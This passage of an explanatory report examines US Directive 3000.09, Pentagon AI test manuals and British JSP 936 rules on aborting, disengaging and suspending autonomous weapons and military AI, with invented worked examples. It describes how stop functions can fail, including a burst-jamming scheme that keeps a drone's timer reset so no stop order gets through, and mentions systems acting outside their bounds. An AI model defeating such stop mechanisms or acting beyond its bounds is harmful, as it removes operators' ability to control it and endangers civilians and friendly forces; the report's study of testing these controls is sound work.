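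A destroyed aircraft can also hurt people. If a range cannot keep a drone over unpopulated land, its safety criteria normally require fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours. If a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours, and each crash over open desert has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a casualty, the expected rate is 0.1 casualties per million hours, which is within the limit. Over a town where the chance is one in 20, the rate is five per million hours, or five times the limit.

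A termination command makes it certain that a stray drone will crash. That may be the safest option over cleared ground, but over a town it may be safer to let the drone fly on while its crew tries to restore the link.

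## Directive 3000.09: abort conditions, operator controls and approval

Range safety rules apply only during tests. For weapons in service, the main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), repeats the governable principle word for word. It also adds details that the principle leaves out: when a weapon must break off an attack, what controls its operators must have, and which officials must approve it.

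The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "all tanks of this model" does not. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

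### When a weapon must break off an attack

Both kinds of weapon must complete an engagement within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only the time limit.

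To comply with this rule, a weapon has to predict whether it can reach a target before its time runs out. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into, 30 minutes to search a square ten kilometres on each side. With three minutes left, it finds a target 12 kilometres away, near the opposite corner. At 50 metres per second it needs four minutes to get there, so it must immediately give up or ask its operator. If it checked only when the time ran out, it would already be three kilometres from the target and still approaching. The directive does not specify what the munition should do after giving up, so its designers have to choose a fallback state.

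If an enemy has jammed the radio link, the munition cannot request operator input, so the rule requires it to terminate the engagement. The 2012 text separately barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to pick their own targets when communications failed. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets whenever the link drops has an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval. But the old rule gave engineers a specific behaviour to build and test.

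A weapon can measure time and position but not its commander's intent. If the munition misidentifies a tractor as a missile launcher in the tenth minute, well inside the square, it can attack the tractor without breaking either limit. Preventing that takes better recognition software or a person who is watching.

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that weapons follow the abort rule, but the directive doesn't quantify that phrase. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. The choice of threshold matters because 29 successful aborts in a row would demonstrate only 90% reliability at 95% confidence, while test ranges require 99.9% reliability from their termination systems.

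### What operators must be able to see and do

The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The 2023 text adds that the interface could, for example, show which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform itself. If Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shooting is right, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready lacked this information. The directive sets no limit on how long deactivation may take.

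Operator-supervised autonomous weapons must meet a stricter standard. They choose and attack targets on their own, but operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed.

That phrase is hard to apply. In a hypothetical case, a ship's automatic gun faces 20 attack drones and fires at a new target every two seconds, hitting each one. A friendly helicopter has strayed among the drones, and the gun's computer has made it the fifth target, so the gun will fire at it eight seconds after the first shot. The operator needs ten seconds to recognise the mistake and press the stop button, which is two seconds too late. By then the gun has destroyed only four drones, and stopping it leaves the ship open to the other 16.

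This gun does not meet the definition if losing one helicopter counts as unacceptable damage. If the threshold is the loss of the ship, pressing the button could cause that loss. A better control would let the operator remove one target from the queue while the gun kept firing at the rest. The operator would still have to act within eight seconds. The directive does not specify whether a stop should end one engagement or all of them.

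The directive also does not define "unacceptable" damage for this purpose. The closest guide is its definition of an unintended engagement, which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. On that reading, the threshold depends partly on the commander and can change between missions. Testers can check a gun against it only if someone writes it down beforehand, for instance as "no shots at friendly aircraft". They could then stage mixed raids with ordinary crews and count how often the helicopter survives.

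The directive does not require an operator to supervise every autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not mean manual control. People can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. With senior approval, they could therefore make all their decisions before launch, after which only the weapon's built-in abort rule could stop it.

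### Who approves a weapon, and who can skip the review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, DOT&E and the AI office supports these officials. It also advises the armed services, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs this review.

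In the first review, officials verify that the design includes the abort rule. In the second, they check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions, that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that someone will monitor it in service. The second checklist does not repeat the abort rule, so whether anyone has seen the finished weapon break off an attack depends on the general testing requirement.

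Four classes of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, and that target only equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again targeting only equipment. The 2023 revision added this class.
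- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The second class would probably include a Patriot battery in automatic mode. Limiting the class to equipment targets would not have protected the Tornado, because a crewed aircraft is still equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, abort conditions and operator controls. The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that Pentagon guidance requires programmes to document why they are exempt.

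In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. After a waiver, the weapon must still meet the abort rule and the interface requirements, but no senior official has to verify that it does. The 2012 text barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

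Commanders in the field must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. For example, they would need specific approval to take a gun that was exempt as a ship's defence, move it ashore and set it to find and attack trucks. The rule on fielding also applies to prototypes if troops use them in operations, but not to weapons in tests, exercises or experiments.

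### When an update removes the way out

The armed service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures have changed too much for the old approval to still fit. Before fielding, testing must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction can introduce new faults, so testers must check after a change that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

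One tool for this is the state transition matrix, a table showing which operating states a system can move between. Suppose the loitering munition starts with four states: search, track, attack and abort. An update then adds a fifth, "re-attack", in which a munition that has missed turns round and keeps trying until it hits something or runs out of fuel. In the table, a 1 means the munition can move directly from the state on the left to the state at the top, or can stay in its current state, and a 0 means it cannot.

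| From | Search | Track | Attack | Re-attack | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Re-attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testers run regression tests, repeating their old trials on the new software. They order an abort during search, track and attack, and it works every time. None of the old trials makes the munition miss, so it never enters re-attack and the update passes, even though the table has a 0 in the abort column of the re-attack row.

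A 0 in the re-attack row's abort column would matter less if the munition could reach abort indirectly, for example by going back to attack first. Engineers can check for such routes by multiplying the matrix, M, by itself. Since the munition can also stay in any state, M² has a non-zero entry wherever it can get from one state to another within two steps, M³ within three, and so on. With five states, four steps are enough to find any route that exists. The re-attack row has a single 1, in its own column, so the row is the same in every power of M. Its abort entry is therefore always 0, which means the munition cannot abort from re-attack by any route.

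The programmers would have to add the missing transition, and the testers would have to make the munition miss and then order an abort. The 2012 directive required tests of every new or revised state. Under the 2023 text, these tests happen "as directed by the DOT&E", so that office has more say over them. The director may also require a new operational test of the whole weapon when the matrix changes.

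The matrix shows whether a route exists but not how long it takes. It can also fail to reflect changes in software that learns from data. If engineers retrain the munition's recognition software, the munition could start attacking vehicles it used to ignore without any entry changing. Testers therefore have to check what triggers each move as well as which moves are possible.

### Acceptable failures and excluded systems

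The directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. It lists causes including human error, jamming, coding mistakes and unanticipated situations. It aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. By that standard, the Tornado shootdown was a failure, even though the Patriot's software did what its designers had specified.

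Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still carries out its mission, so a weapon that avoids failure by never firing would not comply.

This is reasonable for a ship's gun, since holding fire can also get people killed. But someone then has to choose how cautious the weapon will be. Suppose 100 hostile drones and ten friendly aircraft approach a ship. On a strict setting, the gun destroys 60 drones and hits no friendly aircraft, while on a looser one it destroys 95 drones and one friendly aircraft. Either setting could comply with the directive, depending on the mission and what risk officials accept.

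The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines, and the 2023 text also expressly excludes every system that is not a weapon. The governable principle still covers any AI in these systems, but the directive's abort rule, operator controls and approvals do not. For example, these requirements would not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone that strays across a border.

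Software that chooses targets for other weapons is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such software can select and engage targets as the directive describes. Because people still read the definition as applying to the drone or missile, Bondar and Mande want it to name the software as well. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

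### Is the review strict enough?

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive kept significant loopholes from 2012, including the waiver for urgent need. Developers have the least time to test a stop function when the need is urgent. The organisation objects more broadly to autonomous weapons themselves, arguing in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that they would struggle to tell civilians from combatants or recognise subtle signs of people's intentions, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their mistakes. Limits on time and area would do little to prevent such mistakes, because a weapon can misjudge a person anywhere. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

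Defenders of the directive agree that it bans nothing. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the revision, points out that it does not require a "human in the loop" either, and instead requires an "incredibly rigorous" senior review for weapons that are not exempt. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the original directive had taken "a very responsible approach". The US government also argued in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

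It is difficult to judge how well the review works because the Pentagon has disclosed so little about it. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense noted that this meant either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for any that did. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. One unnamed official said that the department had started the new process and was applying it rigorously, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

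Congress has since required the Pentagon, in a law for fiscal year 2024, to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. The next year's law added an annual report, first due on 31 December 2025 according to DefenseScoop (2024). The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver, and those they are still reviewing. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon and giving the waiver's reason and expected duration.

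These reports go to the committees, and the waiver notices may have classified annexes. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly named any weapon it has approved, refused or exempted by waiver. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This could include disengaging or deactivating a system, but the memorandum mentions neither. It also bars any company from having the power to disable an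 AI system that troops depend on, at least without the government's knowledge and approval.

A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a hurried update would weaken testing and review. He warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, and that host countries would then restrict American use of their bases and airspace.

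The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require ways for people to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help testers of one weapon learn from faults in another. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

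The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for refining the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. No new version appears to have become public by December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. The Pentagon could have issued a newer one without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify only the defence committees.

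## The Pentagon's test manuals for AI and autonomous systems

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets broader rules for testing military AI, armed or unarmed. DOT&E issued the manual that December, and operational testers must follow it. Developmental testers have two advisory guidebooks. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. All three documents apply the governable principle to testing, but none specifies how fast or reliable a stop must be.

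### What operational testers must do

The Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing has no separate heading on whether anyone can stop a system. The Department of Defense's AI manual partly fills this gap. When testers judge whether an AI system is effective and suitable for its users, they must also evaluate it against the five ethical principles, including the governable principle. The master test plan must show how the system meets the principles during its actual mission. Programmes on DOT&E's oversight list need that office's approval to depart from these rules.

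Testers must also measure users' "ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". They check how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope. They also count how often the system performs unintended tasks and time its responses. In the invented time budget for a Patriot crew, these measurements would cover the time the crew takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which an engineer's bench test leaves out.

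Under the manual, developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and share a third with testers to check the finished model. Operational testers then need an independent set that developers never see and that has no examples in common with the others. This set should include erroneous inputs and conditions that the training data did not cover.

Secrecy matters when testing a stop function because developers could otherwise fit an alarm to the test. If developers knew that testers would make a drone stray north across a boundary, they could build an alarm that recognised this and little else. Hiding the test data does not solve the similar problem with crews, who may guess that a test is coming, as the Aegis crews did in the 1980s.

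Testers must document unexpected behaviour and emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed but which arises when parts of a system interact. The master plan must also include a plan to monitor the system and its surroundings for changes that call for more tests. The programme manager decides in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Monitoring could reveal, for example, that a drone whose cameras worked well in summer mistakes winter sea ice for boats.

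Once a system is in service, test organisations must support its monitoring and governance, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and ways to return to earlier versions or safer modes when it performs poorly. The manual thus brings back the automatic stops that the Pentagon dropped from the Defense Innovation Board's draft principle. But it mentions them only as examples, so it does not clearly oblige every programme to build one. Returning to earlier software can protect a fleet after a bad update, but it is probably too slow for a drone already heading the wrong way.

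The manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details on evaluating the principles. The Pentagon's AI office manages this collection of assessments, tools and documents, which projects can use from design through deployment. It also tracks how closely projects follow the principles. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, the toolkit links to several tools for detecting and reducing bias. Those tools would help with the equitable principle, but not with timing a stop. A toolkit is easier to update than a formal manual, but relying on it makes testers dependent on an office whose responsible-AI division is understaffed.

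### Methods for finding a faulty stop

The AI guidebook divides the governable principle into four jobs for developmental testers. They should find ways to identify and diagnose undesired behaviour, estimate the system's potential for it, evaluate how well people and the AI work together, and assess the means of disengaging or deactivating the system.

The guidebook also explains why ordinary test plans can miss the behaviour that would make someone want to stop a system. Testers usually try a spread of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. But machine-learning models can fail suddenly after a tiny change in their inputs, at points scattered throughout their normal operating range. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use search software that chooses each new test based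 on earlier results.

A stop function can have the same kind of weakness. Suppose the coastal patrol drone from the earlier example waits ten seconds after losing its radio link, then flies to a holding point. Any valid signal resets the timer. An enemy jams the link in bursts, letting a fragment of signal through every eight seconds. The fragments keep resetting the timer but are too short to carry the crew's order to stop. Nobody could stop the drone during this attack, even though it would pass tests with a clear link and with a fully jammed one.

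Failure path testing could find this fault. Testers deliberately introduce problems, such as invalid inputs, slow networks, full memory or out-of-order events, and check whether the system recovers or fails in a controlled way. A tester who varied the length and spacing of the signal dropouts would eventually defeat the timer. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends automating these tests and repeating them after each code change. But a complex system can fail in too many ways to list.

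System-theoretic process analysis looks for faults in the design and procedures, so it can begin before anything flies. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Next they ask how each command could become unsafe, and finally what could cause that to happen. For an order to stop the patrol drone, the method's four categories of unsafe command might produce these cases:

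- Nobody gives the order, because the crew's map wrongly shows the drone inside its area.
- Someone gives the order when it does harm, for example by cutting the motor over a town.
- The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence, such as after the drone has entered an air route.
- The order lasts too long or ends too soon, so that the drone resumes its patrol while the fault is still there.

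In the Reaper crash at Kanoya, the autopilot returned control to a pilot whose throttle was still at idle, which shows why the last category matters.

The autonomy guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied this analysis to a drone flown by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe "may not be so safe". This is good evidence that standard reviews can miss problems with disengaging a system, though it comes from a single aircraft. The method does not estimate how likely each problem is, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill.

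Code isolation keeps safety-critical software separate from other software, so that an update to the drone's camera software, for instance, cannot alter its stop function. Testers can then check minor updates more quickly. They could also test the separation by overloading the camera software and ordering a stop. A delayed stop would suggest that the camera software and the stop function still share something, such as a processor. The guidebook warns that modular designs can hide such dependencies, so a diagram showing separate components is not enough to justify lighter testing.

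Suppose the drone receives an order to stop and keeps flying. An observer on the ground cannot tell why, but a record of the system's internal decisions might show the reason. The guidebook calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. The log could show that the order never reached the flight software, that the software ranked tracking a boat above the order, or that it wrongly calculated that the drone was already circling. Each fault needs a different repair. Engineers have to design the recording into the system, and it can produce more data than testers can easily examine. Even a full record may not explain a neural network's decision.

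Testing after acceptance can reveal that a system's stop function has become less reliable as crews change, new radio equipment causes interference, and software updates accumulate. The guidebook recommends monitoring fielded systems, repeating realistic exercises, and using red teams, which play the enemy and try to make the system fail. For example, a squadron could hold unannounced drills in which a drone starts to stray. Commanders might be tempted to skip these drills because they would cost money and interrupt normal work.

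### Turning "the drone can be disengaged" into a test plan

A drone could meet the requirement "the drone can be disengaged" after an engineer pressed a button once in a workshop. A stricter requirement, "the drone shall obey every order to stop," is also flawed, because the drone should ignore a forged order from an enemy. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives a similar example of a robot arm that must not touch objects but must grasp a tool. The guidebook advises engineers to use measurable goals where possible, concentrate on what the system must achieve, and write down their assumptions.

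Suppose the patrol drone flies at 50 metres per second and a busy air route begins 1.5 kilometres beyond its patrol area. In 20 seconds, the drone would travel one kilometre past the boundary, leaving 500 metres for its turning circle. The engineers could then write these requirements, with all figures invented for illustration:

| Vague term | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | The drone leaves its patrol area for any reason |
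| Detection | The crew or an onboard monitor notices within 8 seconds |
| Fallback state | The drone is circling, clear of the air route, within 20 seconds of crossing the boundary |
| Reliability | The drone meets both time limits in at least 90% of cases, in every test condition |
| False alarms | Fewer than one per 200 flight hours |
| Jamming | The same limits apply when an enemy blocks the link continuously or in bursts |
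| Authority | The operator on duty may stop the drone without asking a commander |

A programme this close to an air route would probably want better than 90% reliability, but that figure keeps the example small.

The detection and false-alarm requirements are in tension. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. They may produce a detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable.

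The drone's engineers face the same choice. Suppose the drone strays ten times in 1,000 flight hours. On a sensitive setting, the alarm catches 99.9% of these cases but gives a false warning every 20 hours, or 50 in all. Only about one alarm in six would then be real, and crews might start ignoring them. On a less sensitive setting, it catches 99% and gives five false warnings, so about two alarms in three are real, but it misses roughly one more stray every 11,000 hours. Commanders should help choose the setting, because the choice depends on the mission as well as on how well the software performs.

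To check the false-alarm rate, testers need a long period in which nothing goes wrong. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate of one per 200 hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/200). That chance falls to 5% when T is 200 × ln(20), or about 600 hours, so the drone would need that many hours without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the requirement. A single false alarm would raise the total to about 950 hours. Testers could save flying time by feeding recordings of past flights through the alarm software.

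For the stop itself, they could stage the same failure in four conditions:

| Condition | What testers do | What should stop the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Busy night crew | Make the drone stray without warning while the crew watches three other aircraft | The crew |
| Continuous jamming | Block the link completely, then make the drone stray | The onboard monitor |
| Jamming in bursts | Let a fragment of signal through every eight seconds | The onboard monitor |
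| False position | Feed the drone satellite signals that place it inside its area | The crew, using radar, or a monitor that relies on motion sensors |

A trial counts as a success only if the drone meets both time limits. Testers should judge each trial separately, because an average of 12 seconds could include a few stops that took 40.

They should also judge each condition separately. A drone might always stop in three of the conditions but in only 60% of trials with burst jamming. Its average would be 90%, so it would still meet a requirement that combined the results.

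Twenty-nine successes in a row demonstrate 90% reliability at 95% confidence, by the formula used for flight termination systems. But a test that allows no failures would often reject a good system. A drone that stops in time in 99% of trials would complete all 116 trials without a failure only 31% of the time. Testers can allow one failure per condition if they run enough trials in each that a drone with only 90% reliability would have less than a 5% chance of failing at most once.

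| Failures allowed in each condition | Trials in each condition | Total trials | Chance that a 99% reliable drone passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 116 | 31% |
| 1 | 46 | 184 | 72% |
| 2 | 61 | 244 | 91% |

All three plans protect equally well against accepting a bad drone. If its reliability is below 90% in any condition, it has less than a 5% chance of passing that part of the test, and therefore of passing the whole test. The extra trials mainly protect the manufacturer of a good drone from having it fail by chance.

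The pass criteria also need a rule for severe failures. If testers only count failures, a drone that takes 21 seconds to stop is scored the same as one that flies into the air route and never stops. Testers could fail the drone after a single failure as severe as the second, or at least halt the trials until engineers find the cause.

A crew that goes through repeated trials will expect trouble after the second or third staged failure, so testers would need many crews and plenty of uneventful shifts. Most of these trials would have to take place in a simulator, which the Department of Defense's manual calls for when conditions are rare or dangerous. Testers could then use a smaller number of live flights to check that the simulator is realistic. The autonomy guidebook also advises testing how people perform under stress, fatigue and heavy workloads.

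Someone still has to combine the results into a decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about a system. Its authors work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. For the drone, one claim might be that it stops in time under burst jamming. The evidence could include the 61 trials, an analysis of the design and an inspection of the timer's code.

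They warn that separate safety and cybersecurity reviews can each approve a system yet miss a danger that falls between them. Cyber specialists might confirm that nobody can forge an order to stop the drone, and safety engineers might confirm that it circles when ordered, but both teams might fail to check what happens when jamming blocks the order. Under the proposal, programmes would also reassess a system after major changes and manage incidents in service. The framework sets no required level of performance, so officials would still have to decide whether 90% is good enough.

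### What the documents leave out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures of boats. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. DOT&E planned to update the manual when test methods for these matured. The table shows how the three documents treat some typical systems.

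| System | AI manual (binding) | AI guidebook (advice) | Autonomy guidebook (advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone camera trained to recognise boats | Covered | Covered | Covered as part of the drone |
| Drone steering trained by reinforcement learning | Excluded | Covered briefly | Covered |
| Language model that helps staff officers make decisions | Excluded | Introduced, with more promised later | Excluded |

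These exclusions weaken the manual where the governable principle may matter most, because software trained by reinforcement learning decides what a system does next instead of only recognising objects such as boats. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists vehicle navigation, automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning. The general instruction on operational testing still applies to the excluded systems, as does Directive 3000.09 if they are weapons, but testers have to work out more of the procedure themselves. The manual also doesn't explain how to treat a drone that combines supervised image recognition with steering trained by reinforcement learning.

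Generative AI makes unintended behaviour harder to define. The AI guidebook describes testing generative AI as "still in its infancy", partly because people often use these models for tasks that their developers did not train them to do. For example, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers, and was in a sense unintended, but users welcomed it. Testers therefore need a list of the tasks a model may perform as well as a measure of how well it performs them.

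The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the guidebook includes cyber operations and digital communication among the ways autonomous systems act. But an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files would probably fall outside the guidebook's scope.

More than five years after the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles, the same guidebook acknowledged that there were "no clear and established standards" for implementing, testing or evaluating them in autonomous systems. It gives the example of a system that commanders want for an upcoming operation. Using it immediately could save lives, but testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already shown unintended behaviour several times. The guidebook leaves open whether commanders should deploy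 it. A measured stopping time would give them a better idea of the risk, though it would not settle the question.

### How practice compares with policy

In March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*. *Safe and Effective* urged the offices responsible for AI policy to work with engineers on guidance that supports testable measures of compliance with the principles. It used "equitability" as its example of a principle that needs translating into something testers can assess. The governable principle should be easier to translate, since testers can measure times and distances and count failed stops.

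Wallin also warned of "hidden AI", meaning components that use AI without users or testers knowing. A tester who doesn't know that a drone's radio relies on a machine-learning model has no reason to check the radio for sudden failures. The study recommended contracts that require developers to disclose such components, shared simulation tools, and safety rules suited to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life. Such rules might make it easier to run live trials that feed a system a false position or jam its link. The recommendations suggest that practice lagged behind policy, though they do not show how many programmes had these problems.

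Time pressure could widen the gap. At the study's launch, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had defended the principles in 2020, warned that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to neglect testing. If it rushed systems into service, he said, "we will find [on the battlefield] that systems don't work as intended" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*). CSIS's later *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* identified a lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

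The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quotes the National Security Commission on AI, a panel that advised Congress and the president, which concluded as early as 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed". More recently, GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to involve testers in planning purchases, test systems repeatedly during development, and keep seeking users' views. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

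DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* accepted that test policy, staff and equipment must keep pace with AI and autonomy. As of July 2026, however, the AI manual appeared unchanged, and its exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI therefore appeared to remain in force. DOT&E still listed the manual as current that month, and DAU's policy log shows no revision up to April 2026. The Pentagon issued another test manual in February 2026, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), but it deals with cybersecurity.

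## British and NATO rules for switching systems off

The American principle requires that people be able to stop a misbehaving AI system. Britain also requires its forces to take such a system out of service until someone has reviewed it. NATO's principles and the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 are closer to the American wording. None of these documents specifies who gives the order to suspend a system.

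### What Britain requires

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Staff must follow any instruction that uses the word "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. The document covers reinforcement learning and language models, both of which the American test manual excludes. It does not cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low.

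JSP 936 puts into practice five principles the ministry published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle calls for clearly defined means of human control, but none of the five mentions switching a system off. The duty to stop a system appears in the rules on managing risk. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the ministry must halt the system "in a safe manner" until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level".

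When a patrol drone strays, its crew has seconds to disengage it by turning it around. Disengaging the drone would not in itself prevent the crew from launching it again the next morning. JSP 936 would require the drone to stay on the ground until the review, which could take weeks.

Project teams must limit what a system can do, for example by restricting where it operates, how long it runs or which functions it has. These limits help to show when the system is out of bounds. A system can also be out of bounds on ethical grounds. The ministry would have to withdraw software that unfairly marks down women for promotion, even if it never exceeded a technical limit.

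### Who approves a system and who answers for it

Each use of AI receives one of five risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
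| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The rating reflects the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A stop function can therefore lower a project's rating and send the decision to someone more junior. Suppose a fleet of drones flies 10,000 hours a year and strays 100 times, each time towards a busy air route. If the stop works 90% of the time, ten drones reach the route. Officials who assumed the stop always worked might rate the risk as moderate when it should be severe. They could avoid this by using the reliability demonstrated in tests. JSP 936 separately requires projects to show that AI components meet their performance targets, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous.

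Each main UK defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with one, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. People who run medium- or high-risk projects must tell this officer about them. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

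The UK Ministry of Defence calls these officers' role "strategic and facilitative". They must ensure that their organisation has a route for raising problems. They do not test or certify systems or direct their deployment, and someone else is responsible for stopping a misbehaving drone.

### Safety arguments and fallback

British safety rules rely on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the dangers that AI adds and include them in the wider system's safety case. They must also demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs outside its intended operating conditions.

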